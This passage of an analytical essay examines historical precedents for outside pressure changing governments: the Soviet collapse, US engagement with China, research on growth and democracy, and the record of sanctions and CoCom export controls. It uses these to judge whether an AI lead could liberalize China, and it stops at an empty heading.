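Miller thinks the oil explanation puts too little blame on Soviet policy. Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, launched in 1985, cost the budget 15 billion rubles in its first year, about as much as the fall in oil revenue. By 1990 food subsidies had reached 15% of GDP, the same share that the CIA had estimated for all defence spending ten years earlier.

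However, the two losses caused different problems. The government could replace lost alcohol taxes by printing rubles, though this led to inflation and empty shops. To buy foreign grain it needed dollars, which it couldn't print. Miller better explains the budget deficit, and Gaidar better explains the shortage of foreign currency. In both accounts, decisions made in Moscow caused most of the damage, and the West had the most leverage when the Soviet government asked it for a loan.

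### Gorbachev and the republics

None of this obliged a Soviet leader to hold elections. In *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), Archie Brown argues that Gorbachev's own convictions were decisive, and that no other plausible leader in 1985 would have gone nearly so far. Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted* (2001) describes a country that was stagnant but stable and might have lasted many more years. In his account, idealistic communists tried to give socialism a human face and, in doing so, took apart the Party machinery that held the state together. In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok is harsher on Gorbachev. He blames badly designed economic reforms, which gave up central control of money without creating a working market, and Gorbachev's reluctance to use force.

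The public finances are good evidence for this view. Figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth show that the budget deficit rose from 2.4% of GDP in 1986 to 11% in 1989 and 20% in 1991. The economic decline began no later than the mid-1970s, so it cannot easily explain such a rapid increase. Cheap oil explains some of the increase, and Gorbachev's policies explain a large part of the rest.

The break-up needs a further explanation, because Russia and Ukraine could have stopped being communist and stayed in one country. The Soviet constitution divided the state into national republics, each with its own government and a right to leave that nobody expected to matter. In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), Mark Beissinger studied thousands of protests and found that they encouraged further protests. Once Estonians and Lithuanians had defied Moscow and got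 away with it, people elsewhere tried the same, and in about four years independence went from being unthinkable to seeming inevitable. In *The Decline Of Soviet Power*, Katz quotes Gorbachev warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state".

Serhii Plokhy's *The Last Empire* (2014) puts Ukraine at the centre of the final months. On 1 December 1991 more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. Yeltsin did not want a union without Ukraine, and a week later he and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved.

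These explanations are more compatible than the debate between scholars suggests. Decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to change something, Gorbachev chose political reform, and reform let national movements organise while the money was running out. Foreign pressure matters most at the start of this sequence.

### Testing the pressure account

Reagan's admirers often argue that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or gave up because it could not. SDI, nicknamed "Star Wars", was a research programme he announced in 1983 to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles, partly from space.

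Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Party leadership on the defence industry, to test the claim by Reagan's admirers that SDI drew the Soviet Union into a ruinous arms race. The leadership did approve two big programmes of missile defence and space weapons in July 1985, but most of the projects already existed, and the arms industry was using SDI as a reason to ask for money. The decision did not commit anyone to building a working system, and a Soviet commission had already concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Work on a new space laser called Skif had stopped by September 1987, a few months after a mock-up failed to reach orbit.

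By then the government had approved cheaper responses, such as decoys, missiles with a shorter boost phase and weapons against American satellites. It never carried out the missile countermeasures. Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, for example, the Soviet side offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* reports that scholars who searched the Soviet archives found no panicky response to Reagan's rearmament.

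SDI may still have added to Gorbachev's fear of another arms race. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in the Soviet collapse, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, but he is not a neutral judge. Soviet military spending did not simply follow Reagan's. Brezhnev had restrained its growth, and Gorbachev initially planned an increase for 1986 to 1990. The defence burden rose in the early 1980s partly because the economy was growing slowly.

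The timing of reform also fits poorly with the pressure account. Relations were at their worst in 1983, when Reagan announced SDI and new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The Soviet Union responded by walking out of arms talks, and it did not liberalize. The boldest political reforms came after 1987, when relations were improving quickly. This is roughly what we would expect if Kennan was right that hostility slowed reform.

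Supporters of the pressure account can reply that pressure takes time to work, and Brooks and Wohlforth have some evidence for this. As early as 1980 and 1981, Soviet leaders decided that they could not afford to invade Poland, and Wohlforth sees the same reluctance to pay for force in 1989. Gorbachev tried the old methods first, including escalation in Afghanistan, and radically changed foreign policy only in 1988, when his attempt to speed up the economy had plainly failed. But by 1985 the United States had been containing the Soviet Union for almost forty years, and such constant pressure cannot explain why reform began that year. Succession explains the timing better. Three general secretaries had died in under two and a half years, and the Politburo finally chose a younger man.

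The American government does not seem to have wanted the Soviet Union to break up. President George H. W. Bush preferred a weaker, friendlier Soviet Union to fifteen new states, and on 1 August 1991 he told Ukraine's parliament that Americans would not aid those who promoted a "suicidal nationalism based upon ethnic hatred". Soviet nuclear weapons were stationed in several republics, Yugoslavia had begun to break apart violently, and Bush had signed a nuclear arms treaty with Gorbachev the day before the speech. Gaidar adds that when Lithuanian officials asked the American embassy in Moscow whether the United States would support their independence, the immediate answer was no.

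### Communist governments that survived

Communist parties in China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea were still ruling decades after the Soviet Union fell. Some had been under much harsher pressure than the Soviet Union had.

The United States has kept an embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s. When Soviet aid stopped, the Cuban economy shrank by about a third in a few years, but Fidel Castro stayed in power. North Korea lost its Soviet trade at the same time and then suffered a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people, but the Kim family still rules. Vietnam fought a long war with the United States and lived under an American embargo until 1994. It began market reforms in 1986, and Laos did much the same, but the ruling communist party in each country kept its monopoly on power. China began its reforms in 1978, while Washington was courting it as a partner against Moscow,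 and in June 1989 its leaders sent the army to shoot protesters.

Cuba and North Korea are an imperfect test. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that relative decline hurt the Soviet Union so badly because it was trying to rival the United States, and a small country has no such position to lose. Both countries also had help from friendlier governments at times. But if economic strain usually brought down communist governments, these two should have been among the first to fall.

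Other differences match the outcomes more closely. The communist world's three federations of national republics, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all broke up, and none of the five surviving communist states has that structure. The parties in China, Vietnam and Cuba had won power in their own wars and could present themselves as defenders of the nation, whereas most Eastern European governments owed their position to the Soviet army. None of the five let opponents compete for power in national elections, which Gorbachev came close to doing in 1989. There are too few countries to tell how much each difference mattered.

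### What came after

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed three of the fifteen Soviet successor states as free in its 2025 report: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It rated Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Armenia partly free, and Russia, Belarus, Azerbaijan and the five Central Asian states not free. The three free countries had held under 3% of the Soviet population. They had been independent between the world wars, and they had the prospect of joining the European Union as an incentive to reform.

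Russia scored 12 points out of 100. It was much freer in the 1990s, when it had competitive elections and a lively press. But output fell by about 40% over the decade, and many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty and disorder. Freedom House moved Russia from partly free to not free in its 2005 report, and Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine. The former Soviet allies in Eastern Europe did much better, and supporters of containment can fairly count Poland and the Czech Republic as successes. But in Russia, the government that containment was supposed to soften was followed, after about a decade of greater freedom, by another authoritarian government with nuclear weapons.

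### How far the precedent goes

Outside pressure probably contributed. Without a richer rival and its allies, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to spend 15 to 20% of GDP on defence, and their failure would have been less obvious. Even this is uncertain, because Kennan thought the regime needed a foreign enemy and would exaggerate the threat if it had to. There is better evidence that four decades of costly rivalry contributed than that anything Reagan did was important. The evidence is also stronger that outside pressure helped cause the retreat from Eastern Europe than that it helped cause liberalization or the break-up.

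The Soviet Union collapsed when low growth, cheap oil, foreign debt, Western radio broadcasts, an unusual leader and restless republics were all present. Any of these might have been necessary, but with only one collapse to study, historians cannot test which ones were. People can therefore agree on nearly every fact above and still disagree about whether containment was essential or merely happened to be under way.

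China also lacks several of the conditions that made the Soviet Union vulnerable. By most estimates, it spends around 2% of GDP or less on its military, and its factories are central to the global production networks that the Soviet Union missed out on. Russians made up only about half of the Soviet population, whereas the Han make up over 90% of China's, and no Chinese province has a constitutional right to leave, as the Soviet republics did. An AI lead might strain China in ways the Soviet Union never faced, but China would face that strain without most of these weaknesses and with leaders who have studied Gorbachev's mistakes for more than thirty years.

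## Why did trade with the West not liberalize China?

In the 1990s and 2000s the United States treated China very differently from how it had treated the Soviet Union. It encouraged trade, investment and travel, a policy officials called engagement. Many of them expected China to become freer as it became richer and better connected. Amodei begins his argument from the failure of this policy.

### What American leaders promised

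On 8 March 2000, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules and settles disputes between its members, and Clinton wanted to give it the same terms as other members without an annual vote. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) compared the WTO agreement to a one-way street, because China would open its markets while the United States would only keep its own as open as they already were.

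Clinton expected the agreement to change Chinese politics. Only about a third of the economy was private. State-run workplaces had long provided people with jobs, housing, schools and clinics, which Clinton thought gave the Party much of its power. Foreign competition would move people out of state firms faster, leaving the government with fewer ways to control them. People who started companies or worked for foreign ones would get used to making their own choices and "demand a greater say". The agreement would also make it cheaper to get online, and Clinton joked that controlling the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

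Clinton's example of a government giving way was Shenyang, an industrial city where people had protested as state factories closed. Officials there had let some residents vote in local elections, though the Party still chose the candidates. Clinton expected that the officials would not be able to take such concessions back.

Clinton said that WTO membership would not guarantee political reform in China but would force the country to face the choice sooner. A moment earlier, however, he had said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

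Others differed over how certain this was. George H. W. Bush wrote in 1998 that commercial incentives make the move to democracy "inexorable" (MacroPolo, *Matters of Record*, 2019). *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (Johnston, 2019) quotes more cautious people. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told senators in 1997 that progress on human rights was "by no means inevitable", and a business lobbyist for the trade deal testified that it would not create a multi-party democracy. But in 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, said that closed politics could not be a permanent feature of Chinese society.

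The deal had broad support. *China's WTO Accession and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (Barshefsky, 2000) listed former presidents of both parties and every living former secretary of state among the deal's backers. Clinton also cited the support of Ren Wanding, whom the Chinese authorities had jailed more than once for his human rights work, and Martin Lee, who led Hong Kong's Democratic Party. In 2021 a Hong Kong court convicted Lee for his part in a peaceful march.

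The journalist James Mann was among the early sceptics. Years before Axios interviewed him for *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018), he had asked what would happen if China became rich, joined the world economy and remained a one-party state.

### Incomes and freedoms since 2000

Congress approved the trade terms later in 2000, and China joined the WTO in December 2001. The economic half of Clinton's forecast came true. World Bank figures put China's GDP per person at about $960 in 2000 and $13,300 in 2024, a nearly sixfold rise after adjusting for inflation. Chinese officials say private firms provide more than 80% of urban jobs, and over 1.1 billion people in China use the internet.

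China did not liberalize politically. For 2000, Freedom House gave it 7 for political rights and 6 for civil liberties, on a scale where 7 was the worst score. Freedom House now also publishes a score out of 100. China's fell from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the 2021 edition, and *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives it 9 again. Its score for political rights is minus 2 out of 40. It earns one point out of a possible four for its safeguards against corruption and loses three because the authorities are deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of regions such as Xinjiang. It gets 1 point out of 16 for freedom of expression and belief.

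The old scale is so coarse that today's scores would still convert to 7 and 6, but a second source also shows no lasting improvement. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates liberal democracy from 0 to 1, and China has scored below 0.1 throughout the period. Using V-Dem's data, Johnston finds essentially no change in political and civil rights over the years of engagement, and considerable regression in some areas under Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012.

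Chinese society changed more than the government did. Johnston cites surveys in which young, educated city-dwellers and employees of joint ventures with foreign companies tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic than other citizens. This fits what Clinton expected, although people who were already liberal may have been more likely to seek those jobs.

### How the Party absorbed the pressure

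Clinton's argument depended on business owners wanting a government they could hold to account. In 2001 Jiang Zemin, then the Communist Party's leader, proposed letting them join the Party, and the Party changed its constitution to allow this the next year. Bruce Dickson surveyed entrepreneurs and local officials for *Red Capitalists in China* (2003) and found that the two groups had similar political views. Kellee Tsai found in *Capitalism Without Democracy* (2007) that entrepreneurs usually got around bad rules through informal arrangements with officials and seldom organised to change the political system.

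Private business owners had good reasons to cooperate with the Party. Clinton had complained that 80% of business lending went to state-owned "dinosaurs". He saw this as an economic weakness, but the Party's control of the banks also gave private firms a reason to stay on good terms with it. Owners who became too independent could lose a great deal. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, days after its founder Jack Ma criticized them in public.

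Much of the new middle class also depended on the state. In *A Middle Class Without Democracy* (2013), Jie Chen reported that most middle-class people surveyed in three Chinese cities supported the existing system, especially those who worked for the state. If they expected democracy to bring disorder or help poorer people take their wealth, they had more to lose from it as the economy grew.

The government managed the internet by blocking foreign services it could not control and holding Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted. Many platforms now require users to prove their identity, and in July 2025 the police ministry launched a pilot of a national digital identity system. The internet, which Clinton had pictured mainly as a tool for citizens, also gave the police a record of what citizens said.

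The Communist Party tightened control sharply after 2012. In 2013 it issued a secret directive, Document No. 9, warning officials against Western constitutional democracy and civil society. In 2015 the police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. A 2017 law put foreign charities and campaign groups under police supervision, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2000 Clinton had cited China's more than a million non-profit and social organisations as a sign of progress, but Freedom House now describes Chinese civil society as "devastated".

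Xi's decisions may have done as much to tighten political control as Gorbachev's did to loosen it. But the Party had begun tightening control before Xi took power. In 2008, police detained Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, after he helped write a manifesto for democracy.

### Was democracy ever the aim?

The best-known case against engagement is *The China Reckoning* (2018) by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both worked on foreign policy in the Obama administration. They argued that Washington had repeatedly overestimated its power to shape China and that neither trade nor diplomacy had made the country more open. In a reply from Beijing, *Did America Get China Wrong?*, Wang (2018) took seriously their advice that the United States should base its policy on more realistic expectations. He added that Americans had often believed they could change other countries to their liking.

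Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, thinks such critics exaggerate what officials expected from trade. In his account, officials expected trade to liberalize Chinese society but thought the government would follow only if outsiders kept up the pressure and the Party itself changed. Clinton tried and failed to tie China's trade status to its human rights record, and afterwards the United States applied little pressure. Clinton said in 1997 that engagement would draw China into international arrangements in six areas, one of which was human rights. Johnston finds that China became more supportive of existing rules in the other five, which included trade, arms control and the environment.

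MacroPolo adds evidence from Clinton's four main speeches on China and his seven national security strategies. His March 2000 speech was the most hopeful, perhaps because he was trying to persuade a sceptical Congress. In the strategies, Clinton called for progress on human rights in China but never mentioned democratization there, and his plans for promoting democracy focused on Russia, Central and Eastern Europe, and smaller countries in Africa and Asia.

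*Every President Since Reagan Was Wrong About China’s Destiny* (Brands, 2019), a reply to Johnston, points out that officials in several administrations had promised political change in China for over twenty years. In 1993, for example, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the United States sought a peaceful evolution in China "from communism to democracy". Brands argues that if officials did not believe their own promises, they misled the public for decades. He accepts that human rights were rarely central to daily dealings with Beijing, but he thinks the policy's appeal was that trade was supposed to undermine the system without the United States having to confront it.

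Brands is more convincing about what officials expected, and Johnston about what they prioritized. Johnston's own evidence includes a 1997 remark in which Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and called it "inevitable". But in judging whether an AI lead could change China, what officials wanted matters less than whether trade liberalized the government. It could have done so even if Washington had not made that a priority, but so far it has not. Johnston's account leaves open whether trade combined with steady outside pressure would have done more.

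### Does growth lead to democracy?

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed that richer countries were more often democracies, and he argued that economic development helped make them democratic. Scholars call this modernization theory. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that countries become democracies for various reasons but remain democracies mainly when they are rich.

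Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tested both explanations in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), using data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. They found strong evidence that wealth protects democracies. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 at 1985 prices. Dictatorships became more likely to fall as income rose to about $6,000, but above that level they became more stable. Adjusted for American inflation, $6,000 is very roughly $18,000 today. China's income per person, adjusted for its lower prices, is already well above that, so China may have passed the level at which dictatorships are most likely to fall. But the data include few rich dictatorships, so the evidence that they are more stable is weak.

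Carles Boix and Susan Stokes objected in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that many of the richest countries had already become democracies by 1950. A study that starts in that year leaves out some of the cases where growth may have mattered most. When they extended the data back to the nineteenth century, they found that higher income made countries more likely to become democracies and also helped democracies survive.

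In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared compared each country with its own past to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries. Sweden, for example, may be both rich and democratic because of things that happened centuries ago, in which case growth did not cause its democracy. The link between income and democracy disappeared in this comparison, and countries that had grown faster over the last few decades of the twentieth century were no more likely to have become democratic.

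Their result would be misleading if growth took a long time to affect politics. Daniel Treisman found such a delay in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015). Higher income was associated with more democracy 10 to 20 years later, mainly because transitions to democracy tended to come after an established dictator left office. In the short run, faster growth helped dictators stay in power.

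This could explain why China has not changed yet. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* similarly argues that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet". But China changed leaders in 2012, after its inflation-adjusted income per person had roughly tripled since 2000, and the new leader tightened control. One country cannot refute an average tendency, but people who rely on Treisman's finding must now wait at least until Xi goes, and he no longer faces a term limit. Unless they set a deadline, they could say that engagement has not succeeded yet however long the Party rules.

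### Would exclusion have done better?

Trade did not liberalize China, but this does not show that cutting China off would. Trade may have encouraged the government to reform while the Party resisted more strongly, in which case cutting China off would remove a pressure for reform. If trade made no difference to Chinese politics, ending it may make none either.

The case for exclusion is stronger if trade helped keep the Party in power. Brands offers some support for this, saying the Party used prosperity to win over the population and pay for repression. But a poorer Party might rely more on force. The ruling parties in Cuba and North Korea survived far worse economic losses without liberalizing.

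Exclusion could also weaken the people most likely to want reform, if contact with foreigners helped make them liberal. Clinton warned that isolating China would help its hardliners. Johnston imagines a China that the United States had shut out since the 1990s, with a ruthless Leninist party still in charge, a more militarized society and less reason to cooperate on nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this scenario or the happier one in which early containment left the United States safer.

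Under the entente strategy, democracies would first exclude China by denying it chips and later include it by offering it AI's benefits. Amodei hopes that AI could help citizens overcome fear and censorship, which is close to what Clinton expected of the internet. For more than twenty years the Party has offset the pressures Clinton described, so premise 3, that the regime cannot offset such pressures, has already failed once in similar circumstances.

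Outsiders who offer or withhold trade to change China assume that they control something its government badly needs, and that the government will loosen its political controls to get it rather than find a substitute or do without. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied 35 governments that held real but unfair elections. They found that countries with dense ties to the West usually democratized, and that elsewhere outside pressure worked better on weak states than on strong ones. China was not in their study, because its national leaders face no competitive elections, but its size and strength make its government hard to pressure. By contrast, Taiwan and South Korea, the usual examples of growth leading to democracy, depended on the United States for their defence when they democratized in the late 1980s.

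Trade created many ties between China and the West but gave the West little power over the Chinese government, partly because foreign companies feared losing the Chinese market. Excluding China would cut many of those ties in the hope of gaining more power. Exports fell from about 36% of China's GDP in 2006 to about 20% in 2024, so a threat to close Western markets would probably hurt less than it once did. Advanced chips may offer more leverage, but only until China can make enough of its own.

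## Do sanctions and technology denial change governments?

Some people expect an AI lead to change China's politics by straining its economy, and the record of economic sanctions is relevant to that expectation. Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that one government (the sender) imposes to change the behaviour of another (the target). Oechslin (2013) writes that senders' most common stated goal, by far, is to promote democracy by pushing autocrats out.

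### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, split into 204 episodes because some had several targets or changing aims. Each episode was scored from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. An episode in which the sender achieved its whole aim with only minor help from sanctions scores 4 × 2 = 8, which counts as a failure. A score of 9 (3 × 3) means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly achieved.

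By this measure 34% of episodes succeeded. The rate was 51% when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and 31% (25 of 80 episodes) when it wanted regime change or democratization. Among those 80, sanctions succeeded 78% of the time against democracies, 23% against autocracies, and 15% where relations had been hostile beforehand. Hufbauer's 2014 update, *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, counted 22 successes and 51 failures since 1970 in cases where the goal was regime change or democratization. It added that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia had never been amenable to Western sanctions.

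These figures may overstate how often sanctions change the way a country is governed. The category includes attempts to destabilize a single leader as well as attempts to make an autocrat democratize, so an attempt can count as a success without changing it.

Keeping sanctions in place longer doesn't seem to help much either. Hufbauer found that successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. Some of this gap arises because senders stop once they succeed. But the gap doesn't support the idea that sanctions usually work if the sender waits long enough.

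Narrow sanctions succeed less often than broad ones. According to CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time, while most targeted sanctions, including those on a single sector, succeed about 20% of the time. AI chip controls target a single sector, though an unusually important one.

### Pape's recount

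The political scientist Robert Pape thinks even these rates are far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer's team had claimed among the 115 cases in their 1990 edition, and accepted five. Of the other 35, he thought that force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear.

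In eleven of the 40 cases, sanctions were supposed to have destabilized a government, but Pape rejected all eleven. He says five of those governments fell in coups sponsored by the United States, and invading troops, guerrillas or the threat of force decided four more cases. Another was a trade dispute between the Soviet Union and Finland. In the last, South Africa blockaded Lesotho and raided it at the same time, and either might have been enough. The coups in Brazil and Chile replaced elected governments with military dictatorships, so a country can become less free even when the country imposing sanctions gets what it wants.

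The five successes Pape accepted were mostly small, such as Canada's agreement not to move its embassy in Israel. The closest to a change of government was in Nepal. India, angry that Nepal had bought Chinese anti-aircraft guns, partly closed the border, and 13 months later the king gave up power to a pro-democratic government. Pape thinks the king fell mainly because of a domestic crisis.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected to the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). They disagree largely because Pape asks whether sanctions can succeed alone, while Hufbauer's team ask whether sanctions helped. When a target faces both sanctions and an army, Pape therefore usually credits the army. The difference affects how each would judge the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Years of war, corruption and Western sanctions had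 left Syria so poor that it barely paid its soldiers, and many of them did not fight when rebels marched on Damascus. Hufbauer's method could give sanctions some credit for his fall, but Pape's would give them none.

Pape also argues that sanctions fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, and because modern governments are good at finding substitutes. Rulers can also shift the harm to people with less power. In Rhodesia, white living standards rose under sanctions while black incomes fell. Iraq lost 48% of its national income for over five years, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the United States invaded in 2003.

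Pape found no significant link between how much a sanctioned country lost economically and whether it gave in. Hufbauer and colleagues did find one. Excluding Iraq, target countries lost an average of 3.3% of national income when sanctions succeeded and 1.6% when they failed. Even if they are right, this difference is small compared with the losses Iraq, Cuba and North Korea endured.

### Targets that give in early

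Both counts have a selection problem, because a target that is going to give in may do so as soon as it hears the threat. Suppose a sender threatens ten governments and four comply at once. It sanctions the other six, and one later gives in. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 17%, although the sender got its way five times out of ten.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers threatened sanctions as well as imposed ones. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, the sender never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27% if the target has to give in at least partly and every case with an unfinished or unknown outcome counts as a failure. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases with unknown outcomes are left out.

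Under the looser definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. The success rate was 46% in cases that ended as threats and 37% in cases where the sender imposed sanctions. But almost half the cases are trade disputes, in which a government can back down without giving up much. Morgan and colleagues record whether a sender was trying to destabilize a regime, but they give no separate success rate for that aim.

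The selection problem probably matters less for regime change than for modest demands. A government can release a prisoner to avoid sanctions and carry on as before, but a ruler who must give up power to avoid them has little reason to comply, whether the sanctions are threatened or already in place. The selection problem also gives little reason for optimism about China, because the United States imposed its chip controls years ago and China did not give in.

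### Do sanctioned rulers fall?

Other researchers ask whether sanctioned rulers are more likely to lose office, regardless of what the sender wanted. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, followed leaders in many countries over time and found that they are. But senders may choose leaders who are already likely to lose office. Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, accounted for that risk, used better data on how leaders lost office, and found a considerably smaller effect. She concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets.

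The effect of sanctions also depends on the kind of dictatorship. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997 in *Dealing with tyranny* (2010). Dictators who ruled through personal patronage were more likely to lose power when sanctioned, because they needed aid and taxes on trade to pay their supporters. Sanctions had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes, which raised more tax at home and spent more on repression and on buying support. China is a single-party state with a large domestic tax base and no need for aid. Xi Jinping has made its rule more personal, but the Party's finances still resemble those of the regimes that withstood sanctions.

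A ruler who feels threatened may also become more brutal. Wood's *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (2008) found that sanctions were associated with more state repression between 1976 and 2001. Peksen and Drury's *Coercive or Corrosive* (2010) found that political freedom fell under sanctions between 1972 and 2000, both immediately and over the longer term, and that comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones.

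Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman got a more hopeful result in *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (2015). They sorted sanctions against authoritarian countries from 1990 to 2010 by stated purpose. Sanctions in general did not make the targets more democratic, but those that explicitly demanded democracy were associated with more democracy and a higher chance that the leader or regime would change.

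These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Sanctions might make a ruler somewhat more likely to lose office and also more likely to jail his opponents while in office. The studies also cover different periods. After 1990 an isolated dictator could no longer turn to Moscow for money, which may be why von Soest and Wahman found better results from sanctions than studies that include the Cold War.

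Selection bias is harder to dismiss. In a companion article, von Soest and Wahman found that Western governments were more likely to demand democracy from vulnerable regimes, often after a coup or a stolen election, and some of those regimes might have become more democratic anyway. China has never been that sort of target. After the 1989 massacre in Beijing, Western governments imposed fairly mild sanctions and lifted most within a few years.

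Results can also change with small statistical choices. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues re-ran the analysis with many combinations of variables in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013) to see which findings persisted. Sanctions were consistently linked with success when they imposed high costs on the target or involved an international institution, which were among the few factors with such a link. The United Nations is unlikely to act against China, which has a veto in the Security Council.

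In *The Lancet Global Health* (2025), Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot used death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 to estimate that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 560,000 deaths a year. The estimate depends on how well they separated the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that led to them. It does suggest that ordinary people suffer much of the harm, as Pape argued. Chip controls should do far less harm of this kind than cutting off a poor country's trade, but they should also put less strain on the population, and the hope that they will change the government depends on that strain.

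### South Africa and Cuba

South Africa is the strongest case for sanctions. The United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo in 1977. In 1985, during an uprising in the black townships, Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans, and the government had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt. The next year the US Congress banned new investment and many imports, overriding Ronald Reagan's veto. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, released Nelson Mandela in February 1990, and in 1994 black South Africans helped elect Mandela president. South Africa liberalized and then changed its regime without the involvement of a foreign army. Pape's list does not include it because the edition whose cases he re-counted came out in 1990, while apartheid was still in place.

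Economists still disagree about how much sanctions contributed to ending apartheid. In *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?* (1999), Philip Levy argued that trade sanctions had cost the country little. He gave more weight to black resistance, the inefficiency of apartheid and the collapse of communism, which made white South Africans less afraid of Mandela's party. The banks probably did more damage than the trade bans, and they were worried about repayment as well as apartheid.

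White South Africans could also vote their leaders out. In a 1992 referendum, nearly 69% of white voters backed de Klerk's negotiations. Many saw themselves as part of the West and resented being excluded from it, including from international sport. Their government needed foreign capital and faced a large opposition movement whose leaders were willing to bargain. The CCP faces no national elections and no organised opposition on that scale, and China is a net lender to the rest of the world.

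The parts of the campaign most like technology denial were the least effective. South Africa developed its own large arms industry when it was cut off from foreign weapons. It made petrol from coal to reduce its need for imported oil, and it secretly built six nuclear bombs, which de Klerk's government later dismantled.

Sanctions have done much less in Cuba, where the Communist Party has survived the American embargo. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that the embargo failed as coercion, though they note that it demonstrated American resolve and punished the Cuban population.

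Fidel Castro had outside help for most of his rule, first from the Soviet Union and later from Venezuela, which sent cheap oil. He could also blame shortages on the United States, and discontented Cubans could leave. After large protests in July 2021, the courts jailed hundreds of people. According to official figures, the population fell by about a tenth over the next two years, mostly through emigration, and many of the people most likely to demand change ended up in Florida.

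The American terms have also given Cuba's leaders little reason to make partial reforms. Under a 1996 law, the president cannot lift the embargo until Cuba has a transitional government that has legalized political activity and includes neither Fidel nor Raúl Castro. But Barack Obama relaxed parts of the embargo starting in 2014 without demanding as much, and Cuba did not liberalize then either.

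### How CoCom worked

A country that imposes sanctions normally demands something and promises to lift them if the target complies. Technology denial often comes with no demand. The United States has not told China what political reform, if any, would end the chip controls. Pape calls this kind of policy a strategic embargo, which keeps critical goods from an adversary to prevent or delay improvements in its armed forces. He leaves such embargoes out of his count because they are not meant to coerce. The success rates of sanctions are therefore only a loose guide to what chip controls might do.

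Technology denial can slow the development of a capability, make it more expensive, or change the government that wants it. Evidence that a policy has had one of these effects is not evidence that it has had another.

The longest test was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. It operated from Paris without a treaty. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on three lists of controlled goods, covering weapons, nuclear technology, and industrial products with military uses.

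Each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. If a company wanted to sell a listed computer to the Soviet Union, its government could ask the committee for an exception, and any member could block the request. The members regularly argued about what to control. The Americans usually wanted longer lists than the Europeans, who had more trade to lose. The members closed the committee in 1994, after its main target, the Soviet Union, had collapsed.

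### What CoCom delayed

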